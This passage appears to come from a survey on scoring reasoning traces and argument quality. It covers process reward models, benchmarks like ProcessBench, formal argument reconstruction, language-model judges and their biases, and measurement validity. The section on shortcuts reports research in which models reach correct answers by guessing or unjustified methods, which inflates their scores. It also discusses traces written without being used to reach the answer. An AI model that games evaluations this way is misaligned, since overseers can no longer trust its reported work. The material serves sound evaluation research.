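An entailment model takes two passages and predicts whether the second follows from the first. Developers usually train it on labelled sentence pairs made for research on inference or fact-checking. Some train it on correct traces into which a language model has inserted errors. To score a step, developers give the model the question or the earlier steps as the first passage and the step as the second.

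A process reward model is a language model that returns a number for each step instead of predicting the next word. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built several in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They took a model already trained on mathematics, replaced the layer that predicts words with a small network that outputs one number, and trained it on hundreds of thousands of solutions. During training, they compared the number at the end of each step with that step's label.

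A critic model is a language model prompted to judge reasoning steps, and it needs no extra training. Developers can prompt it to judge the whole trace, judge a single step, or locate the first error. A critic can also work through the problem in writing before it answers, which Zheng and colleagues think is why the best critics outperformed the process reward models they tested. Some developers combine critics with process reward models by having a model write a critique and then convert it into a score.

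### Correct steps and useful steps

A process reward model learns whatever its labels record. Developers get those labels in three ways. They can pay people to mark each step, as in PRM800K, a public collection from 2023. They can have a language model mark the steps instead. Or they can use Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model finishes the solution several times from a given step and developers count how often it gets the right answer.

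Zhang and colleagues ran eight completions from each step. If three reached the right answer, the step's "soft" label would be 3/8, or 0.375. Its "hard" label would be 1, because they counted a step as correct if any completion succeeded. Requiring more completions to succeed made the resulting scorers worse.

Monte Carlo labels record how useful a step is for reaching the right answer, but developers often treat them as labels for whether the step is correct. A model can reach the right answer after a bad step by recovering from the error or guessing, and it can fail after a good step because the rest of the problem is hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that a scorer trained on these labels is partly a value model, which predicts future success, when it should judge the step already written. The method also needs a known answer, so it wouldn't work for the bus text.

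Zhang and colleagues trained otherwise similar scorers on the three kinds of label and tested them on two tasks. One was finding errors in ProcessBench. The other was choosing the best of eight solutions to a problem, where only the final answer counted:

| Source of labels | Training solutions | Finding errors (F1) | Choosing the best of eight (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
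| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

The three scorers rank in the opposite order on the two tasks. A scorer that spots a faulty step in a solution with a correct answer does well on the first task but may lose a point on the second by passing over that solution for one with a wrong answer. The differences in the last column are small, however, and none of the scorers beat a simple vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2 per cent of the time. A developer who tested scorers only on choosing among answers would have learned very little about whether they could check steps.

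The two automatic methods work better together. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the first error was. That left about 40 per cent of the data, but a scorer trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

### From step scores to one score

Suppose a scorer gives the four steps of a trace 0.9, 0.95, 0.2 and 0.9. The score for the whole trace depends on the rule for combining them:

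| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.74 |
| Minimum | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.15 |
| Last step | 0.9 |

The minimum or the product of the step scores suits scorers trained on labels from people or judges, because these scorers estimate the probability that each step is correct, and a single wrong step can invalidate a proof. If errors are independent, the product is the probability that every step is correct. It falls as steps are added (ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60), so the result depends on how the trace is divided into steps. The minimum is less sensitive to length, but it can give the same score to a trace with one weak step and a trace with five.

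Using the last step's score to rate the whole trace suits scorers trained on Monte Carlo labels. Each step's score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, and the last one already takes the whole trace into account. Multiplying the scores would count the same risk repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues compared the minimum, the product and the last step's score. The last step's score worked clearly better for Monte Carlo scorers, and the other two worked better for scorers trained on labels from people or judges.

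Averaging the step scores is hard to justify for a proof, because a proof with three good steps and one bad one fails but can still have a high average. The average makes more sense when each premise supports the conclusion independently, since the others still count if one fails.

Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step doesn't guarantee that the intermediate steps affect the result. In four of the public process reward models that Zhang and colleagues examined, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40 per cent of solutions. That step usually states the answer, so these models often ranked solutions by their answers.

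### Finding the first error

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions. For each solution, a scorer must locate the first error or report that there is none. In one problem, the task is to find a whole number *n* from 0 to 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208° but then uses the rule cos θ = cos (180° − θ). That step contains the first error, because the rule is false. For example, cos 30° is about 0.87, but cos 150° is about −0.87.

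Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error because the steps after it are hard to classify. If a solution wrongly finds that *x* = 2 and then correctly doubles it to 4, people can reasonably disagree about whether the doubling is an error.

Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled the solutions and could see the reference answers. Each solution started with three annotators, and the researchers added up to two more until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30 per cent of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed, so the test leaves out many of the cases on which experts differ. Even among the faulty solutions kept from the hardest set, the first three annotators had all agreed on only 47.8 per cent.

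F1 has a special meaning in ProcessBench. It combines a scorer's accuracy on faulty solutions, *E*, with its accuracy on correct ones, *C*:

F1 = 2EC / (E + C)

A scorer that never reported an error would have *C* = 100 and *E* = 0, so its F1 would be 0. The scores below are out of 100. GSM8K contains school problems and Omni-MATH contains olympiad-level ones:

| Scorer | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four sets |
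|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, a process reward model with Monte Carlo labels | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Process reward model trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o as critic | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, trained on the filtered labels | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| o1-mini as critic | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

These results date from 2024 and January 2025, and the figures for GPT-4o and o1-mini are a poor guide to how well current models work as critics. Progress among process reward models looks slower. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) still found a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM model the strongest overall in its comparison. The paper's own method did 4.2 per cent better on MATH, one of the four sets. A scorer trained on automatically generated labels got a very low F1, which fits the earlier evidence that the quality of labels matters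 more than their quantity.

Other test sets cover more kinds of reasoning or error. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes MR-Ben, which includes medicine, biology and computer code as well as mathematics, and PRMBench, which labels each step with specific types of error. A language model created PRMBench's errors by altering correct steps, and a scorer that catches these errors may still miss the ones that models make on their own.

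### Using one scorer for several criteria

Developers often use the same scorer for groundedness, step validity, coherence and utility. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published results to see whether scorers that do well on one criterion also do well on another:

- **Step validity and groundedness:** the link was weak. One entailment model was good at checking steps against the question and its documents but trailed the critics by more than 10 percentage points at checking inferences.
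- **Step validity and coherence:** the link was strong. Scorers that could spot a contradiction between steps could usually also spot a missing assumption.
- **Step validity and utility:** the link was weaker than for coherence, and scorers trained on utility did worse at finding errors than scorers trained on step validity.

The results for entailment models suggest caution about reusing a fact-checking model to check reasoning. Confirming that a document gives Buddy Rich's birthplace as New York is closer to matching two sentences than to following an inference. The strong link for coherence is less conclusive because it comes from comparing scorers with one another, and a more capable model may simply be better at both tasks. A developer would still need to test whether one score can replace the other on the same trace.

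Two scorers can also disagree when both are meant to measure reasoning quality. Pathak and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between their rubric judge and a process reward model across all traces. The correlation rose to 0.78 among the traces that the generating models were most confident about.

### Correct answers with invalid steps

The 51.8 per cent given earlier for correct answers with invalid reasoning comes from Omni-MATH, where annotators found an error in 259 of the 500 solutions that reached the correct answer. The share was 3.5 per cent for school problems, 18.8 per cent for the competition problems in MATH, and 32.2 per cent for OlympiadBench, which is olympiad-level like Omni-MATH. Open models from 2024 wrote all of these solutions, so the figures don't apply to current models.

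Step scorers are most needed for solutions that reach a correct answer through a faulty step, since checking the answer won't expose the error. Most of the early scorers missed these solutions. On the 259 Omni-MATH cases, Zhang and colleagues found that Math-Shepherd located the first error 14.7 per cent of the time and the scorer trained on PRM800K 28.2 per cent. Their own best scorer located it 64.5 per cent of the time.

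Two models with the same accuracy can also differ in how they reason. Pathak and colleagues tested small open models and found two that each solved 63.6 per cent of a set of mathematics problems. When a judge scored the reasoning in the traces each model was most confident about, the two models' scores differed by 16.5 points out of 100.

### Restating an argument in logic

None of these scorers proves that a step follows. Formal reconstruction tries to, by translating an argument into a language in which a program can test logical validity. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, used it to find mistakes in peer reviews of AI research papers. Their system works as follows:

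1. A language model restates the reviewer's criticism as a list of premises and a conclusion, adding any premises the reviewer left unstated.
2. The model translates the list into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "and", "not", "if", "all" and "some".
3. A program called a solver tests whether the premises guarantee the conclusion. If they don't, the model tries again.
4. The model translates the formulas back into English, and a language-model judge decides whether the result is faithful to the original criticism. If it isn't, the model starts over, up to a limit of 10 rounds.

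With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the language model, every reconstruction was logically valid. People rated their faithfulness at 4.5 out of 5 on average.

The purpose of the reconstruction was to check each premise separately. Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours labelling 657 questions and criticisms from reviews, including 1,748 premises. They found that 15.2 per cent of the criticisms were wrong or rested on a false premise. Eight language models agreed with the students only moderately, with F1 of 0.4 to 0.5 and kappa of 0.3 to 0.4. The reconstruction helped, since agreement was significantly higher when the models judged separate premises than when they judged whole criticisms.

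The system worked less well outside science. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) found that it turned arguments from experience or analogy into strict deductions that the writers hadn't made. Their new version gives the model instructions for different types of argument and looks for fallacies first. It also divides faithfulness into accuracy, completeness and parsimony, which means leaving out premises the argument doesn't need. The solver helps with parsimony by deleting any premise that no proof of the conclusion uses.

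They compared it with the old system and with plain prompting. The last column shows how often a judge found each method's reconstruction more faithful than the new system's, leaving out ties:

| Method | Logically valid (%) | Preferred to the new system (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting gpt-oss-120b | 40.8 | 26.4 |
| Prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 60.8 | 48.0 |
| Prompting GPT-5.2, highest effort | 80.8 | 48.8 |
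| Old system | 100 | 21.4 |
| New system | 100 | – |

The 100 per cent is less impressive than it looks because both systems keep revising until the solver accepts the result. Faithfulness is a harder test, and on it the new system barely beat a prompt to GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged faithfulness and also ran the new system, so its judgements may have been biased towards its own output. Its choices matched human judgements 89.5 per cent of the time.

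Reconstructions can also be useful for training. Ryu, Chu and colleagues produced 3,175 reconstructions and trained small models on those without fallacies before training the models on other tasks. For one model, this raised F1 on a legal reasoning test from 54.7 to 62.9.

### What the added premise does

On average, 41 per cent of the premises in those reconstructions were not stated in the original texts. Adding premises is a normal part of interpreting an argument, but it makes it very easy to produce a logically valid one.

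In the bus text, statement 2 (*R*) is "Electric buses cost less to run" and statement 1 (*S*) is "The city should replace its diesel buses with electric ones". The step from *R* to *S* is not logically valid as it stands, but adding the premise "if *R*, then *S*" makes it valid. Ryu, Chu and colleagues use a premise of this kind for arguments that were not meant as deductions.

The same trick works for any argument. "Electric buses are blue, so the city should buy them" becomes logically valid with the premise "if electric buses are blue, the city should buy them". The solver would accept both arguments, which now differ only in whether the added premise is true. Deciding that is almost the same as deciding whether the original reason was any good.

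The wording of the added premise also matters:

| Premise added to statement 2 | Is the argument logically valid? | What someone still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Whether lower running costs are a good enough reason |
| If electric buses cost less to run, the city should replace its diesel buses with them | Yes | Whether lower running costs are a good enough reason |
| The city should replace its buses with anything that costs less to run | Yes | Very little, since this would commit the city to bicycles |
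| The city should switch to buses that cost less to run unless it has a stronger reason not to, and it has no stronger reason | Yes | Whether the purchase price, charging or range is a stronger reason |

The third row makes the writer look foolish, while the fourth suggests a careful writer and fits the whole text better, since statements 4 and 5 deal with a reason not to switch. But a system that saw only statements 2 and 1 would have no evidence for choosing between the two rows. A faithfulness judge can reject a premise that contradicts the text, but it can't recover the writer's assumption if the writer never settled on one.

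The result can then depend on how the system combines its verdicts on the premises. Ryu, Jang and colleagues tried two rules on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or more counts as true. One accepts an argument only if every premise is true. The other takes a weighted average, with weights from 0 to 2 and lower weights for trivial premises. Suppose a checker scores statement 2 at 5, with a weight of 1, and the linking premise in the second row at 2, with a weight of 2. The argument fails the first rule because the linking premise scores below 3, but it passes the second with an average of (5 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 3 = 3.

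The checker weights linking premises because many of them are trivially true. In the bus text, however, the linking premise is what the city council would argue about. If the checker classified it as trivial and gave it a weight of 0, the argument would score 5 out of 5 based on the running costs alone.

Formal reconstruction is still useful for arguments like this one because it turns a vague doubt about whether a reason is good enough into a sentence that people can dispute. It also catches arguments that fail even with generous added premises. But a reconstructed argument should not score higher for being logically valid, because the system would have kept adding premises until it was valid.

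### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A trace can pass all these checks even if the model did not use it to reach the answer. For example, a model that has memorized the answer to a well-known problem can write a flawless derivation for it, but might have given the same answer without one. A step scorer would correctly give every step full marks because it evaluates only the text, not how the model arrived at the answer.

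One measure comes closer. Conditional V-information, which Lee and Hockenmaier include in their survey, is the amount by which a trace makes the answer easier to predict:

information = log g(a | q, t) − log g′(a | q)

Here *g* is the probability that a model gives to the answer *a* after reading the question *q* and the trace *t*, and *g′* is the probability that another model gives it after reading only the question. If the trace raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the score is log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits. A high score shows only that a reader could use the trace to predict the answer, and a trace that simply gave the answer would score very well. To find out whether a model relied on its steps, researchers would have to change or remove some of them and see whether its answer changed.

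Some traces openly show a model reaching the answer by a method other than the one the problem called for. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (August 2026), Ren, Zhai and colleagues looked for shortcuts in solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. They counted a solution as a shortcut if it used guessing, a numerical search or a formula recalled without justification in place of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. A panel of language models judged the solutions, and no model judged its own.

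The share of solutions with shortcuts was 2.2 per cent on easy problems, 28.3 per cent on competition problems and 37.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The figures for the two harder sets include some weak models, and fall to 16.1 and 26.3 per cent with only the newest version of each model family. Among answers that counted as correct on the harder sets, the share with shortcuts ranged from 8.2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 44.1 per cent for GPT-4.1. It was 21.0 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 23.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

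The panel agreed with human experts on 75.4 per cent of a sample of solutions. It caught 61 per cent of the shortcuts the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the solutions they considered clean. Ren and colleagues conclude that the true rates must be higher than the ones they report, but this holds only when shortcuts are common, as in their sample, where 35.2 per cent of solutions had them. If the true rate were 10 per cent and the panel made errors at the same rates, it would catch about 6 shortcuts in every 100 solutions and wrongly flag about 15 others, for a reported rate of 21 per cent. The lower figures in the study could therefore be too high.

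A second experiment gives better evidence that the shortcuts inflated scores. Ren and colleagues told models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to decline problems. On hard mathematics problems, the strictest instructions cut accuracy from 50.6 to 37.3 per cent, but the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 41.2 to 35.2 per cent. The models declined 27.3 per cent of the problems.

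Some shortcuts are sound reasoning. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root of the number, about 200,162, and tested primes near that value until it found six with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But the answer is certain because a whole number has only one set of prime factors, so a step scorer would have no error to find. An examiner should mark the solution down only if the purpose is to test number theory, rather than just to find the six primes.

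## Rating argument quality with a language-model judge

No solver can determine for a city council whether one trial is enough evidence for a whole fleet, or whether a state grant would satisfy a sceptical resident. Developers usually use a language-model judge for questions like these. A judge will give a mark on almost any criterion, including ones it is bad at judging, so developers need to choose the set-up carefully and compare the judge's marks with people's.

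### Setting up the judge

A developer can ask the judge to score one text or to say which of two texts is better. With scores, 1,000 texts need only 1,000 calls, and a teacher can compare each score with a pass mark. Comparisons spare the judge from deciding what a 3 means. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, cite earlier research in which people found comparisons easier and made them more consistently. They turn the results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength, γ, and estimates the chance that text *i* beats text *j*:

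P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A text with a strength of 3 should beat a text with a strength of 1 in 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent, of comparisons. The strengths are only relative. If every argument for electric buses is poor, the least poor one still comes first, so a council that wants to know whether the case is good enough needs scores.

The judge can give one overall rating or rate each criterion in a separate call. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) used ten yes-or-no categories and repeated each call three times, for 30 calls per student answer. Separate calls cost more, but they stop the judge's rating on one criterion from influencing the next. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, in *Leveraging Small LLMs for Argument Mining in Education*, rate each part of an essay in its own prompt but always include the full essay, since the quality of each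 part depends on the argument around it.

Examples in the prompt can show the judge where people draw the line between a 2 and a 3. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) found in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that four labelled examples helped most judges. The correlation between Gemini 1.5 Flash's and people's ratings of summaries rose from 0.47 to 0.60. But GPT-4o's accuracy in rating emotional support fell from 65 to 55 per cent, so developers should test whether examples help with their own task. Telling judges to reason step by step worsened results in 45 per cent of cases.

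A reference answer works well when a good text has to contain particular facts, but for the bus question it could lead the judge to mark down a sound argument that the reference answer doesn't mention. Developers can also require the judge to quote the sentence that earns the credit, so that a program can check that the sentence is in the text. The program has to tolerate small differences, since Lindahl found that models often corrected spelling mistakes when they copied a text. A correct quotation doesn't prove that the judgement is correct, because the judge could quote statement 5 word for word and still be wrong about whether the grant answers the objection.

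A panel of judges helps if its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they all make the same mistakes, the panel is still right only 80 per cent of the time and costs three times as much as one judge. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, panels did no better than single judges with examples.

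### Agreeing with itself and agreeing with experts

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues compared two early models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, with experts and students on the 15 dimensions of the 2017 taxonomy. They ran each prompt at least three times and treated the runs as separate annotators. When the prompt asked only for a rating, alpha between runs was 0.98 to 0.99 for PaLM 2 and 0.73 to 0.76 for GPT-3.5. Alpha among the three experts was 0.40. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, PaLM 2's alpha fell to between 0.76 and 0.78.

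These figures show that the models' scores are repeatable, which is much easier to achieve than agreement with experts. A judge that gave every text 3 out of 5 would be perfectly consistent across runs, but it would score the bus text the same as a text with no argument, and its kappa with any expert whose marks vary would be 0. Three runs of one model are also more like one person marking the same essay three times than like three people marking it once.

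To compare the models with people, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues used only texts to which all the experts, or all the students, had given the same score. Overall, PaLM 2 agreed with people more than GPT-3.5 did, and its alpha reached 0.71 for appropriateness and global relevance. But the experts were unanimous about appropriateness on only 53 texts, and such texts are probably the easiest to rate. PaLM 2 also gave no rating about 23 per cent of the time, mostly because of its content policies.

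The study also found that adding five sets of PaLM 2 ratings to the experts' ratings raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.50. This is weak evidence that the model helps, because five model runs and three experts make 28 pairs of annotators, and ten of those pairs compare PaLM 2 with itself. Adding only one set of its ratings lowered alpha to 0.37.

### Newer comparisons with people

Lindahl gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the guidelines that human annotators had used to mark up argumentation in Swedish texts. The task was to find arguments rather than to rate them. In 30 editorials, the annotators marked premises and conclusions, and in nine forum threads they marked argumentative passages. The table gives alpha for whether each word belonged to an argument:

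| Annotators | Editorials | Forum threads |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| People and GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| People and Claude | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| The two models only | 0.26 | 0.43 |

Lindahl concludes that both models annotate about as well as people. The results for Claude support this better than those for GPT-4o, which marked only 34 per cent of the words in the editorials, while the two people marked about 60 per cent. The forum figures are a weak test because eight people had annotated the threads. Adding a model contributes only 8 of the 36 pairs of annotators, so even a poor annotator would barely move alpha. The last row shows that the two models agreed with each other more than the people did. This matters to anyone planning a panel, because the models may share habits that people don't have.

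Ocampo and colleagues had 12 open models compare pairs of arguments for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. The best, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, gave the same answer as a person 52.9 per cent of the time when the prompt included examples and 52.3 per cent without them. The possible answers were A, B and a tie, and always answering A would have matched people 46 to 48 per cent of the time, depending on the dimension. Repeated runs of the same model agreed much more often, with answers differing across three runs in under 8 per cent of cases.

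The paper reports a kappa of 0.493 for the best model and calls it moderate. But it also reports 0.29 for random guessing, which should score about 0. If the model used each answer about as often as people did, its kappa, as defined earlier, would be only about 0.22. Some of the disagreement may come from the human labels, since only one crowd worker judged each pair. None of the models is newer than early 2025, so the result is a poor guide to the best current judges.

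Research on essay scoring is more extensive but no more consistent. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. The most common measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. Reported values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many fell below 0.70, a common benchmark for automated essay scoring. A single study reported values from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the prompt and the essays.

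Li, Chen and colleagues did not average the results because the studies measured and reported agreement so differently. Some published only their best result. Agreement tended to be higher with detailed rubrics, example essays and well-known public datasets, but the comparisons were not controlled well enough to show why. The models' training data may also have included the public essays. Almost half the studies used GPT-4, and most scored essays for language learning, where grammar and vocabulary can count as much as the argument.

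*Exposía* (2026) tests newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on students' research proposals and their peer feedback. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the human raters roughly as well as they agreed with each other. Its agreement with them was about 0.80 on one task and 0.85 to 0.90 on the other, compared with 0.76 and 0.88 among the raters themselves.

However, these figures measure quadratic weighted agreement, which doesn't correct for chance. *Exposía* uses it because chance-corrected measures can mislead when nearly all the marks are the same. With the usual weights, the invented judge that always gives 3 out of 5 would also score well. It is never more than two points out, so its agreement can't fall below 1 − 2²/4², or 0.75, and would be 0.875 if the experts used all five marks equally often. The comparison with human raters is therefore more informative than the absolute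 values, but even that doesn't show that the model can rank proposals.

### Good averages and bad marks

A judge can match the average human rating and still be wrong about every text. Suppose experts give four essays 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the judge gives them 5, 4, 2 and 1. Both averages are 3, but the judge has ranked the essays backwards. A school could use these scores to find the average standard of its essays, but not to mark individual students.

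Comparing marks text by text would reveal the problem with that judge, but agreement measures based on this comparison can still make smaller errors easy to miss. In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), which used mathematics answers marked mostly from 0 to 4, Claude Sonnet 4 had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.808. This is above the paper's threshold of 0.80 for operational use, yet the model gave the same mark as people only 53.9 per cent of the time. GPT-5 gave the same mark 83.9 per cent of the time and had a kappa of 0.951. A one-point error lowers quadratic weighted kappa only slightly, but it can determine whether a borderline student passes or fails.

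Overall figures can also hide failures on particular dimensions. In the study by Mirzakhmedova and colleagues, the models had the most trouble with sufficiency. GPT-3.5 disagreed systematically with experts on both local and global sufficiency, and PaLM 2 disagreed with students on global sufficiency. This may be partly because GPT-3.5 tended to give middle marks when it had the expert definitions, while the experts gave most texts the lowest mark for global sufficiency. Sufficiency is also hard to judge because the judge has to notice what is missing. The bus text doesn't mention charging or range, so a judge that assesses only the sentences present could easily give it full marks for answering objections.

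The three broad dimensions in the study by Ocampo and colleagues show no such weakness. Agreement was 53.0 per cent for both logic and dialectic, and 52.8 per cent for rhetoric. This may be because each dimension combines several narrower qualities. Developers who care about sufficiency should test it separately.

### Order, length and family

Many judges favour whichever text comes first. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, presents each pair of texts in both orders. On overall quality, judges picked whichever text came first in both orders for 16.4 per cent of pairs, and whichever came second for 5.4 per cent. They gave the same verdict in both orders for 70.3 per cent. The bias towards the first text appeared on all five criteria and in all five languages. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found far less bias in some of them, with an average position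 bias of 0.020 for three Claude models and 0.004 for Kimi K2.5.

The evidence on how strongly judges favour longer answers is contradictory. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favoured them by 11.3 percentage points more than people did, the largest gap of any judge. GPT-4o-mini also had the largest length bias in *Reliability without Validity*, but there it was only 0.010. The two studies measured different things, and *Reliability without Validity* used a single rubric and warns against generalising from it. Comparing judges with people makes sense because a longer text may be better.

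*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates useful length from padding. When the longer text contained padding, Gemini and Llama judges tended to prefer it, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter text, at −0.12. When the shorter text was incomplete, all the judges correctly chose the longer one at least 88 per cent of the time. A developer therefore can't assume which way a judge's length bias runs.

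Judges may also favour text by the same model or a related one. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives a range of 10 to 25 per cent for this bias, based on earlier work, but simple comparisons can exaggerate it. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so *Who Judges Matters* (2026) says researchers must control for text quality. Even a preference for its own wrong answers may have another cause, since a model that couldn't solve a problem may not recognise a wrong solution by anyone. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answers with how often it favours wrong answers from a model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

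### What calibration removes

Calibration means adjusting a judge, or its marks, to remove known errors. The simplest kind corrects the scale. If a judge gives every essay one mark more than the experts do, subtracting one fixes every mark. Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect, and Calderon and colleagues credit them with bringing judges' marks for summaries closer to the spread of people's marks. But correcting the scale can't help if the judge ranks the essays in the wrong order or gives them all the same mark. If a judge gives every text a 3, for example, subtracting one just gives every text a 2.

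To correct for order bias, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts conflict. This removes the advantage of coming first, but it doubles the number of judgments, and the developer doesn't learn which text is better when the result is a tie. In *Judging the Judges*, swapping the order lowered accuracy on a set of deliberately misleading pairs by 11.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7.5 for Gemini Pro and 6.5 for Llama. Ties may explain some of this, since a tie is wrong whenever one text is clearly better.

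Reasoning step by step was the best single strategy for three of the judges on those misleading pairs, and Claude reached 87.0 per cent accuracy with it. Calderon and colleagues got much less favourable results. The difference in tasks may explain this, because reasoning can expose an attractive wrong answer but may do little to help predict how people will rate a summary.

Using a judge from a different model family should reduce self-preference, though it won't remove biases that the families share. To reduce length bias, a developer can either tell the judge to ignore padding or cut the texts to the same length. Cutting can remove the reply to an objection, which often comes near the end of an argument. The developer should check any corrected scores against new human labels, since removing a bias doesn't guarantee better scores.

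### When a judge may replace an annotator

No fixed kappa can settle whether a judge is good enough, because people agree more on some tasks than on others. The alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues asks instead whether the judge represents a group of annotators about as well as one of its own members does. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts that they have all labelled:

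1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each text, measure how well the judge's label matches the remaining annotators' labels, and do the same for the annotator who was left out.
3. Count how often the judge matches at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator matches at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the annotator's lead over the judge is significantly smaller than an allowance, ε, which reflects the cost of human work.
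5. Repeat for each annotator and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose three experts rate 100 arguments and the developer leaves out expert A. On one argument, A gives a 1, the judge gives a 2, and the other two experts give a 2 and a 3. The judge matches one of those two experts and A matches neither, so the judge does better on this argument. Over all 100 arguments, the judge does at least as well as A on 80, and A does at least as well as the judge on 85. A's lead is 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05.

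Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. With ε at 0.2, the judge in the example passes against A, because a lead of 0.05 is significantly below 0.2 (*p* is about 0.007). With ε at 0.1 it fails, because 100 texts are too few to show that the true lead is below 0.1. Passing therefore means that any loss in quality is small enough for the developer to accept in return for the saving, not that the judge is as good as an expert. Someone has to choose ε before seeing the results.

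At least one of the six models tested passed on nine of ten datasets with some form of prompt, but success depended heavily on what the judge had to rate. Without examples, no model passed on the summaries overall, although most passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. For argument quality, a developer would need to run the test on each dimension separately.

The test also depends on the quality of its human labels. It becomes hard for any judge to pass when annotators disagree a lot, and it can become too easy when nearly all the labels are the same. In the expert ratings behind the 2017 taxonomy, a judge that gave every text the lowest mark for global sufficiency would match the majority on 76 per cent of the texts. It might well pass, even though it would never identify a text that answered its objections. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test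 for unbalanced labels, and developers should also check that the judge gives higher marks to the few texts that deserve them.

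## Testing whether the score measures argument

A scorer can agree with human raters without measuring argument. Students who argue well often spell well too, so a program that only counted spelling mistakes could match teachers' marks fairly closely. It would score a well-spelled essay with no argument too highly, but a sample of ordinary student work might contain very few of those. Developers therefore need to test scorers on texts that argue well but are poorly presented, or the reverse.

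### What measurement validity requires

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. A scorer that suits a teacher's purpose may therefore not suit a council's.

Messick described two ways a score can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the score misses part of the quality it should measure, as when a scorer gives the bus text credit for a reply without checking whether statement 5 answers statement 4. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than that quality affects the score, as when a scorer raises the mark when the writer changes "buy" to "purchase".

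Michael Kane, who later worked at ETS too, treats validation as an argument in its own right. Suppose a council scores two proposals and funds the one that got 4 out of 5 instead of the one that got 3. Its decision rests on several assumptions:

- The scorer applied the rubric correctly to both texts.
- Another run, or another judge, would have given about the same scores.
- Texts that score well on this rubric also argue well by the standards the council cares about.
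- A difference of one mark is a good enough reason to choose one proposal over the other.

Kane drew on Toulmin's model, in which each of these assumptions would be a warrant that may need backing. Reliability figures provide backing only for the second. Agreement with human raters gives some support to the third, but unreliable labels limit that agreement, and the raters may themselves give higher scores to polished writing. The tests below are meant to find cases where the third assumption fails.

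### Transfer to new data

A scorer may have learned patterns specific to one dataset instead of anything general about argument. Developers can check this by testing the scorer on a dataset from another source. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, ran this kind of test for one of the field's most basic tasks, deciding whether a sentence is an argument. They reviewed 52 papers with datasets from 2008 to 2024 and kept 17 datasets, which contain about 345,000 labelled sentences. The sources include student essays, medical abstracts, US presidential debates and tweets. From each dataset they drew 850 arguments and 850 other sentences.

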